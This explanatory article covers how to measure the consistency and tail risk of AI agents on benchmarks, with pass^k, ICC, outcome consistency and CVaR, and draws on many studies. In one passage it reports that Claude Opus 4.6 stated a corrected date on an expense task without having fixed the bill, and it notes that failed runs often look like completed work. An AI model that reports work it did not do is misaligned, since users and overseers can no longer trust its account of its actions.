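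Wang found that a beta distribution with α = p and β = 1 − p fits many benchmarks well. Since α + β = 1, the ICC is 0.5 whatever the model's average, so half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs. This is a reasonable first guess if you have only one benchmark run, but Wang also found that better models tend to have success rates closer to 0 or 1, which means a higher ICC.

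Treating repeated runs on the same problem as independent results gives the wrong error bars. Zhou and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 99 problems under each of two prompts, for 495 runs per model and prompt. Five runs on one problem give less information about new problems than single runs on five different problems. If error bars for performance on new problems ignore this, they are too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ICC), where m is the number of runs per problem. This factor is 1.99 for five runs and the median ICC, and the measured factor was 2.05. For predicting the model's score on the same 99 problems, the same error bars are almost twice as wide as they should be, because they count fixed differences in difficulty as luck.

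Buran and Čadek use the beta-binomial a little differently in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. They start with the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and add one parameter for any variation beyond that. The addition greatly improved the fit on a mathematics competition and on a test of tool use. The ranking of agents barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. Ignoring the extra variation may matter little to someone who only wants to know which agent is best overall, but it matters more to someone comparing two close agents.

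### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH, a Swedish technical university, ran the largest of these repeat-run experiments. They tested three open models, each with two sets of agent software and at two settings of randomness, for a total of 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark where agents fix reported bugs in real software. This produced 60,000 attempts at a task.

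The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and their standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who runs a benchmark once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of two or three points by chance alone.

The published average and standard deviation are enough for a rough variance split. One agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym software, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently, their good and bad luck partly cancels out in the average, and the variance of a benchmark run's score is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. Turning this around gives:

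within-task variance = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

total variance = 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23

About half of the variance is therefore within tasks. Two benchmark runs should disagree on about 22% of the tasks (2 × 0.11). That is more than 100 tasks, even though the two scores would typically be only about two points apart.

This estimate is imprecise because ten scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Another published result offers a check: the agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. A beta-binomial with an ICC of 0.5 predicts 59% and 13%, and one with an ICC of 0.6 predicts 54% and 17%. The within-task share is therefore probably closer to 40% than 50%, which would still mean that about 90 tasks have different results in two benchmark runs. Wang advises evaluators who have the results for each task to calculate the split from those, because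 the spread of a few overall scores gives a much noisier estimate.

The calculation also requires the tasks to be independent. A shared cause of failure, such as a broken tool, would make the scores vary more, and the formula would overstate the within-task variance.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the same request should always produce the same answer.

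In the KTH experiment, however, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting for all six combinations of model and software. Lowering the temperature could also reduce average scores. DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler software fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 makes 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The chips that run a model perform huge numbers of such additions in parallel. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other users' requests are in the same batch, so it can differ between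 two identical requests.

A tiny difference usually changes nothing, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores, and the model then writes a different word. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the two runs can diverge further. Agents' runs also vary for other reasons, such as changing search results and tool timeouts.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler software, lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 only delayed the first difference, moving its median position from token 5 to token 56.

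In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of both runs were identical. Then, in one run, the model planned to search for a particular piece of code, and in the other, it planned to check Django's source code. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

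Potamitis and colleagues found a similar result for methods of prompting a model in *ReasonBENCH*. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Clearer instructions raised the average without narrowing the spread, and more reasoning effort reliably increased only the cost. Some of the methods have the model judge its own partial solutions. When the researchers replaced these judgments with perfectly accurate ones on a number puzzle, the average rose and the spread narrowed.

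Temperature sometimes matters. When Wang compared models on questions about short pieces of code, most of the variance was within tasks at a temperature of 0.8 and between tasks at 0.2. A small difference may have fewer chances to grow in a short answer than in an agent's long run. In either case, evaluators have to repeat the runs to learn how much a model varies, because they can't infer it from the temperature setting.

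### How a steady average hides unstable tasks

An agent that passed or failed each of 500 tasks by the toss of a fair coin would be as unpredictable as possible on any given task. Yet the standard deviation of its benchmark score across runs would be only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that results on individual tasks are steady.

This is how the overall index in *AgentLens* could have a standard deviation of only 0.94 around a mean of 67.28 while half of the test cases changed result. The within-task variance calculated above implies that the pass rate on the automatic checks would vary by about 6 points between benchmark runs. But this pass rate is only one of six components of the index, so a 6-point change in it moves the index by one point. The other five components, which are grades from an AI judge, varied less. *AgentLens* attributes 60.5% of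 the index's variance to the automatic checks. It treats the small standard deviation as a sign that 32 cases are enough. That is fair for tracking an agent's overall quality, but it gives a programmer with one of the 16 unstable cases little assurance about the result of a single run.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found unstable tasks in much newer agents. They used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that sorts scores into pass, partial and fail. Five agents each ran the same 50 tasks five times. The share of tasks whose result changed category between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models weren't always steadier, since the share was 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 38% for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, five agents had 180 first-run passes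 in total. In 68 of these cases, the same agent failed the task in at least one of its five runs.

The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. In a larger set of runs by Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, the between-task variance was 0.143 and the within-task variance was 0.040, which gives an ICC of 0.78. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median task's score had a standard deviation of only 0.007, but the unstable tasks had a standard deviation of 0.350. An ICC of 0.78 counts as good by the usual medical standard, yet of the 24 tasks that the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

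Sediqin and colleagues also compared the repeated runs with the score originally recorded for each task. Among unstable tasks, those recorded as passes scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average when repeated, depending on the agent, and those recorded as failures scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher. Some change is inevitable, because an unstable task recorded as a pass can only get worse. Over all the tasks, the drops and gains nearly cancelled out, changing the average by no more than 0.03. A buyer who sees only a vendor's successful demonstrations sees no failures that could improve to offset the drops, and can expect some of the successes not to repeat.

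The measure of instability also varied between sets of runs. With identical settings, 25% of Sonnet 4.6's results changed category in the set of 87 tasks, compared with 46% in the separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks. The data can't show whether this large gap was due to chance or to some change in the provider's service.

### Small repeat effects and large remainders

One result in *ReasonBENCH* seems to contradict this. Potamitis and colleagues attributed only 1.2% of the variance in their scores to differences between repeated runs when they compared prompting methods, and 0.6% when they compared models. Yet the top method beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained.

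The explanation is that the repeat effect measures how far all of a system's results on a benchmark rise or fall together from one run to the next. Suppose a model solves question 12 and fails question 40 in its first run, then does the reverse in its second. Its score is the same both times, so the repeat effect is zero, although both results changed. The analysis has no category for a change on one question in one run, so this variation goes into the remainder, which was 24.8% for methods and 26.7% for models.

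We would expect a small repeat effect and a large remainder if results on different questions change independently between runs. The KTH agent shows the same pattern. The variance of its benchmark score was 0.015², or about 0.1% of its total variance of 0.23, while 40% to 50% of the total came from repeated runs on the same task. For a single user, the remainder in *ReasonBENCH* is a much better guide to run-to-run luck than the repeat effect, though it may also include other effects, such as grading errors. It isn't directly comparable with one minus the ICC of a single model, because the total in *ReasonBENCH* also includes differences between systems and between benchmarks.

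The 77% figure fits as well. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, it means that the two methods' averages differed by only about one standard deviation of a benchmark run. The repeat effect was small compared with the differences among all the questions and methods, but about as large as the gap between the top two methods.

A team with only one task has no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, where they had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of agent software and model, with 52 runs each, and scored every result by the chance that the program ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715, and the best result that followed the rules scored 0.770. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107,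 more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work. When the researchers compared two pairings using three runs of each, the one with the lower average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

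## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

The within-task variance and the ICC describe how much a model's results change between runs. Users tend to have more concrete questions, such as whether an agent will file the same weekly report correctly five weeks in a row. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs on a task succeed, measures this. If a user instead wants to know whether at least one of five attempts will fix a bug, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

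### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose that an evaluator runs a task m times and that c of the runs succeed. To estimate the chance that k runs would all succeed, the evaluator can imagine picking k of the m runs at random and work out how often the pick would contain no failures. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n, which is zero if k is larger than n. There are C(m, k) possible picks, of which C(c, k) contain only successes and C(m − c, k) contain only failures. Averaging over tasks gives:

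pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = average of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

If a model succeeds in four of five runs of a task, four of the ten ways to pick three runs leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because every pick of three includes a success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives both formulas as unbiased estimates, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. The formulas require independent runs, and k, the number of runs picked, can't be larger than m, the total number of runs.

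For GLM-5.1's results in *AgentLens*, the formulas give:

| Runs (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) | Average score to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 53.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% | 20.0% |

### Why raising the average to a power gives the wrong answer

The values in the last column of the table are far below pass^k, although the calculation looks like a natural shortcut. If a single task has success rate pᵢ and its runs are independent, the chance of k successes in k runs is pᵢ to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) states this rule and adds that real runs often deviate from it because they aren't fully independent. But even when runs are independent, the rule doesn't work for a benchmark average, because tasks differ in difficulty. The imaginary model A, for example, has a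 pass^5 of 70%, not 17%.

For two runs, the gap is exactly the between-task variance from the previous section:

pass^2 = p² + between-task variance

For GLM-5.1, this is 0.526 + 0.071, or 0.597, as in the table. For any number of runs, pass^k lies between two limits:

p^k ≤ pass^k ≤ p

Model B is at the lower limit and model A is at the upper limit.

These limits can be far apart. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran GPT-5.4 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, and it averaged 65.36%. It solved 128 of the tasks (25%) all 20 times, far more than the 0.02% predicted by raising the average to the 20th power. A beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0.55, roughly what the published results imply, predicts 29%. So evaluators can make a reasonable guess at pass^k from the average and the ICC, but not from the average alone.

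### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Their benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a particular request. The agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a written policy. For example, the airline doesn't allow changes to basic-economy tickets, so the agent should refuse to change one but can offer to cancel it and book a new flight. The grader checks that the final database matches the only outcome the policy permits and that the agent gave the customer any information they needed. The customer's request is the same in every run, but the wording of the conversation varies.

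Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits work like programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct attempt, but that a customer-service agent has to be right every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average but had a pass^8 of about 25%. That was a poor result for a shop, though much better than the 2% expected if every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success.

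In Sierra's τ²-bench, released in June 2025, the agent has to guide a customer who can also take actions. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 and added spoken conversations and work with large document collections. Leading models now routinely average over 80% on the older shop, airline and telecom tasks, so the new banking tasks are more informative. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 of them. The agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and some of its own tools, and a task requires 18.6 of the documents on average. The rules also interact. For instance, the bank rejects any credit limit increase while a dispute is open, so when a customer asks about both, the agent has to handle the requests in the right order.

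| Model and setup on the banking tasks | Average (pass^1) | All four runs succeed (pass^4) | pass^4 / pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, at the launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, in a later update | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the relevant documents | 39.7% | 26.8% | 68% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). The last column uses a ratio from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test in Southeast Asian languages. The ratio is the chance that a success on a random task will be followed by three more. It tends to rise with accuracy, so it doesn't measure consistency alone.

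GPT-5.5's improvement is large, but the two pass^4 figures correspond to only 9 and 20 of the 97 tasks. GPT-5.5 also used more reasoning effort and could choose among several search methods, so the better model may not account for the whole gain. The search method can matter a good deal. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 averaged 24.7% with another method, slightly less than its best, but reached a pass^4 of 13.4%. Retrieval isn't the only difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed most runs even when given the right documents.

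Average scores have since risen further. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. It doesn't report pass^k. With an average of 51.3%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%, so a bank can't tell from these scores which of the three models it could trust with a recurring job.

### Thinkingbox: 20 runs on each of 507 tasks

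Li and colleagues, at Microsoft and several universities, ran models enough times to see which tasks each one solves dependably. Their test environment, Thinkingbox, resembles τ-bench but covers more kinds of work: online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model.

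Each run starts from a fresh copy of the company's records. The customer's opening request is always the same, but a language model writes the customer's later replies, so the conversations differ. A run passes only if the final records match the correct ones exactly. Missing refunds, unrequested changes, crashes and other technical errors all count as failures. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's reply, for example to see whether it revealed confidential information.

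The table shows seven of the stronger models. A task is "always solved" if the model succeeded in all 20 runs, "never solved" if it succeeded in none, and unstable otherwise.

| Model | Average (pass@1) | Always solved | Never solved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 | 67 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 | 58 | 347 |
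| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra succeeded every time on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once, 476 compared with Astra's 360. The two models are about as close as real models come to the imaginary A and B.

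A model that solves a task 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of solving it in 20 straight runs, so in later use it will occasionally fail some of the tasks that 20 runs marked as "always solved."

### Choosing between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.4's average is seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but its results are unstable on two thirds of the tasks, compared with a quarter for Astra. The published confidence intervals imply an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.55 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Astra. These estimates and the task counts are enough to compare the models for several kinds of user.

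| What the user needs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run on a random task | 65% | 58% |
| Success in both of two runs on the same task | 55% | 55% |
| Success in all of 20 runs on the same task | 25% | 46% |
| At least one success in 20 runs on the same task | 91% | 71% |
| Success in a later run after one successful trial | 84% | 94% |
| Success in a later run after one failed trial | 29% | 9% |

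GPT-5.4 is the better choice for the traveller with a single request, if the request resembles these tasks. It is also the better choice for a firm with 10,000 varied requests if all failures are equally serious, since the firm can expect about 700 fewer failures.

A company that wants to automate one recurring process without reviewing the results should probably choose Astra. GPT-5.4 no longer has an advantage when the same task has to succeed twice, and a beta-binomial estimate puts Astra ahead when it has to succeed three times, by about 53% to 50%. A trial run is also more informative with Astra. If it succeeds, the process will probably keep working, and if it fails, the company can quickly give the job to a person or another system. GPT-5.4 is more likely to pass the trial and then fail on later runs.

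The difference is larger for a company with many recurring processes. Suppose it tests each one 20 times and automates only those that never fail. If its processes were these 507 tasks, it could automate 231 with Astra and 128 with GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 is the better choice for someone who can recognise a failure, undo it and try again, because it failed all 20 runs on only 45 tasks. Kimi K3 would be slightly better still. However, many failed runs in this test look like completed work, which makes retrying harder than it appears from these figures. A later section covers this problem.

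The choice is usually easier for a buyer who can pick any of the models, because Claude Opus 5 has both the highest average and the most tasks that it always solved. GPT-5.4 is better only for users who can retry, since Claude Opus 5 never solved 106 of the tasks.

Some features of the test limit how far these comparisons generalize. Most of the models, including both GPT models, ran at medium reasoning effort, and another setting might change the order. The simulated customers are always cooperative and never change their minds, so real ones might make every model less steady. They also sometimes make things up. In an audit, automated judges flagged 10.4% of their follow-up replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported or contradictory, compared with 1.7% for Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of such flags across models, and the audit didn't include Astra. Even so,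 the simulated customer may have caused some of GPT-5.4's instability.

### Why the counts are safer than the published pass^20

Li and colleagues also publish a pass^20 figure for each model. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks the model solved every time. That estimate scores a task with even one failure as zero, so it can't separate weak models. Li and colleagues therefore used (c/20)^20 for each task, where c is the number of successful runs. Grok 4.3, for example, solved no task in all 20 runs, but its published pass^20 is 0.72%.

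The estimate (c/20)^20 is too high on average. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 36% of a solved task. If the true success rate on a task is 90%, the chance of 20 straight successes is 12%, but the estimate averages 26%.

The bias helps models with many nearly solved tasks. GPT-5.4's published figure is 30.62%, but its count gives 25.2%. Astra's is 46.89%, and its count gives 45.6%. Claude Opus 5's published figure is 47.53%, which is exactly its count of 241 divided by 507. If even one of its 160 unstable tasks had 19 successes, the biased formula would have given at least 47.6%, so this entry probably comes from the unbiased formula. The published column therefore understates Claude Opus 5's lead over the other models, and the counts are a better comparison. Claude Opus 5's count is only ten tasks higher than Astra's, a difference that could easily be luck.

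### Reliability as more than repeated success

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, treat repeated success as one part of reliability. They also measure whether an agent copes with rewording and technical faults, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its mistakes do. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

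Their measure of whether results repeat is called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = (1/N) × Σ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. With five runs, it scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which is the within-task variance on a reversed scale, without the correction for few runs. GLM-5.1's results in *AgentLens* would score 0.59. With five runs, a model that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score about 0.2 on average, not 0, so scores from small numbers of runs are slightly too high.

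An earlier version of the formula was much harsher. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard for the project, explains that the team had divided an estimate of the variance by too small a maximum. The result was negative for every task with mixed outcomes, and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs of a task therefore scored zero, the same as one that succeeded in three. Readers who compare outcome-consistency figures should check that they come from the corrected version.

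Even with the corrected measure, an agent can score high by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, and only four of the other 14 agents scored higher. An agent with an average success rate of p can't score below (2p − 1)², so one that nearly always fails must score high. The ICC, by contrast, can be low even when a model fails consistently, as it was for GPT-4o on questions that the model nearly always failed. Pass^k avoids both problems because it counts only successes, but it mixes consistency with accuracy.

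### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They find that across two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while this score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

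Part of the gap comes from how the scores work. Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under faults or rewording to its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker already scored 0.92, so robustness had far less room to improve than accuracy. The study also doesn't establish a permanent limit, because its newest models predate GPT-6 Astra. In the Thinkingbox tests, GPT-5.2 had 386 unstable tasks, GPT-5.4 had 334, GPT-5.6 Sol had 358 and Astra had 129. Consistency barely improved over the first three models and then improved sharply with Astra, even though Astra's average score was lower than those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

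The researchers also found that GAIA's correct answers were in a file that agents could open and on websites that agents could visit, so they blocked access to both before the final tests. Otherwise, an agent that looked up the same answer five times would have appeared perfectly reliable.

If an unreliable agent can recognise its likely failures, a person can check those results and leave the others alone. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then measured calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the results it rates at 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for its successes than for its failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone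 decide what to check.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scored 0.80 for calibration but 0.54 for discrimination. A firm that had staff review only this agent's least confident results would catch few more failures than if it picked results at random.

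### Does enough capability make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy is not enough, although they accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. They point out that current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. They add that developers can investigate a fixed set of failing tasks and users can avoid them, but neither can do much about failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

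The limits on pass^k show how close to perfect a model has to be before users can rely on its average alone. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 20 successes in a row on the same task can still be anywhere from 82% to 99%. At 99.9%, it is at least 98%, so few users would need a separate measure. The leading models' averages of over 80% on the older τ-bench tasks are far below that level, and at 80%, pass^4 could be as low as 41%. The Thinkingbox results also support the researchers' reply, because Astra was less accurate than GPT-5.4 but solved far more tasks every time.

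### Is consistency always desirable?

Consistency can also be a disadvantage. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, and a model in training has to vary its attempts to discover better methods. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

This is sensible, but it makes their combined reliability score less useful, because the score gives fixed weights to properties that matter only to some people. For example, an auditor may care whether an agent takes its steps in the same order each time, but a customer who receives the right refund probably won't.

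An agent that solves a task only some of the time can still be useful to someone who can check the results. Outcome consistency gives the top score of 1 to a task that an agent never solves and the bottom score of 0 to a task that it solves half the time. Yet a user who gets five independent attempts and can reliably recognise a successful one has a 97% chance of getting the second task done, compared with no chance for the first.

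## Measuring the worst outcomes

Pass@1, pass^k and outcome consistency count failures but don't measure how much harm each one does. A user who gets a single run may care more about how bad a failure could be than about how likely it is. To measure that, an evaluator has to assign each outcome a loss, which is the harm to the user in money or on some other scale.

### What a failing mark hides

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read patient records and order tests, medications and referrals. They ran two small open models at two temperatures on 50 tasks, repeating each task five times with identical inputs, for 1,000 runs in total. They compared the agents' orders as well as the pass/fail results.

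In five runs per task at a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not others. On 28, it changed the medical content, such as the test code, the recorded value or, on three tasks, the dose. Yet on 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing grade.

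Some of the orders would never have reached anyone. On 12 tasks, the model sent its orders to different addresses in different runs. When the researchers sent an identical order to both kinds of address on a working copy of the record system, the system accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders and reports success for any order it can read, so the agent had no chance to notice the mistake.

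Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't rate how dangerous the differences were. Their models were also weak. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at this setting, and neither model passed a task all five times while changing what it ordered. The study is good evidence that a model can act very differently in runs that get the same verdict, but it doesn't show how often this happens with stronger models.

Partial credit shows differences between runs that a pass/fail mark hides. In *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68, 0.21 and 0.00 in three runs of a staff-grievance task, and Qwen's scores on the expense-reimbursement task ranged from 0.80 to 0.10. All of these runs failed under the benchmark's strict standard, which requires every check to pass.

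But these scores measure progress rather than harm. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 on the expense task after dating a bill one day early. It noticed the error, planned to correct it, and later reported the correct date without having fixed the bill. On another task, it scored 0.24 after creating a customer record under a contact's name instead of the company's and attaching two invoices and a payment to it. An agent that gave up immediately would have scored 0 but left the accounts untouched, and their owner might well have preferred that.

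### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

Once each outcome has a loss, an evaluator can sort the losses from smallest to largest and look at the upper end. A quantile is the loss at a given position in this order. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95% of cases don't exceed. In finance, a high quantile of losses is called value at risk, or VaR.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. If q(u) is the quantile at position u, then:

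VaR at level β = q(β)

CVaR at level β = 1/(1 − β) × the integral of q(u) from u = β to u = 1

For 100 equally likely tasks and a level of 95%, this is just the average of the five largest losses.

Two imaginary models, C and D, each attempt 100 tasks. Model C loses $10 on every task, while model D loses $1,000 on one task and nothing on the other 99.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
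| Mean loss | $10 | $10 |
| Median loss | $10 | $0 |
| VaR at 95% | $10 | $0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $10 | $200 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $10 | $1,000 |

The means are equal, but D looks safer by VaR because its one loss lies beyond the 95% point. CVaR includes that loss because it averages the five worst tasks, which for D gives $1,000 / 5 = $200. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR because a quantile contains no information about the losses beyond it.

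A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This gives the wrong answer when many losses are equal. D's VaR is $0, and all 100 of its losses are at or above $0, so the shortcut gives $10 instead of $200. Averaging exactly the worst 5% of cases is safer.

VaR can also discourage diversification. Suppose two models each have an independent 4% chance of ruining a $1,000 job. A firm that gives whole jobs to one of them has a 95% VaR of $0, because 96% of its jobs go well. If it splits every job equally between the two, the chance of losing at least half a job is 7.8%, so VaR rises to $500. CVaR falls from $800 to $516, because the firm now rarely loses a whole job.

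The choice of CVaR level also matters. Suppose a model E loses $100,000 on one task in 10,000 and nothing otherwise. Its mean loss is $10 and its CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is $200, the same as D's. Over the worst 0.1%, however, CVaR is $1,000 for D and $10,000 for E. A user who could survive a $1,000 loss but not a $100,000 one would need the comparison at 0.1%, because the 5% level doesn't distinguish the two models.

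None of this works on pass/fail marks. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, CVaR over the worst 5% is the failure rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. A model that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time therefore both have a CVaR of 1. Pass/fail marks don't record how severe a failure is, so CVaR calculated from them can't measure severity.

### Ranking whole distributions

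Stochastic dominance compares two models over the whole range of outcomes, so the user doesn't have to choose a level. One model has first-order dominance over another if its chance of losing more than a given amount is never higher than the other's, and is lower for some amounts. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then choose the dominant model. Neither C nor D dominates, since C is more likely to lose something and D is more likely to lose more than $10.

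Second-order dominance is easier to meet. It requires a model's CVaR to be no higher than the other model's at every level, from the single worst case to the average of all cases. C has second-order dominance over D because C's CVaR is always $10, while D's is $10 over all the tasks and higher over any smaller share. This is useful because every risk-averse user, whether mildly or extremely cautious, should prefer the dominant model, as Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*.

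A dominant model can't have the worse average, because "all cases" is one of the levels. If D's one loss were $900, its average loss would fall to $9, and C would no longer dominate. The firm with 10,000 varied requests would then choose D and save about $10,000. A person with one request and little money might still choose C, which loses $1 more on average but never loses more than $10.

The standard deviation isn't a good substitute, because it counts better-than-average results as risk. Suppose one model always loses $10, and a second loses $10 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. The second is never worse than the first. Its mean loss is $9 and its standard deviation is $3, so a buyer who adds the two scores it at $12. The first model scores $10, so the buyer wrongly picks it.

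In practice, one model rarely dominates another completely, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how far each pair departed from dominance and ranked models by the average departure. Flan-T5, a very old open model, came sixth by how often it beat the other models but close to last by second-order dominance. In the first ranking, its frequent wins made up for some very poor answers. This can't happen with pass/fail results, because the model with the higher success rate always dominates.

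### Social harm in the worst 5% of answers

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges, who didn't know which model had written an answer, rated it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The researchers combined the four ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1, then converted it to a scale without an upper limit:

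log-risk = −ln(1 − H)

They did this because H did little to distinguish the models in the tail. Ten of the 11 models averaged above 0.96 on H over their own worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
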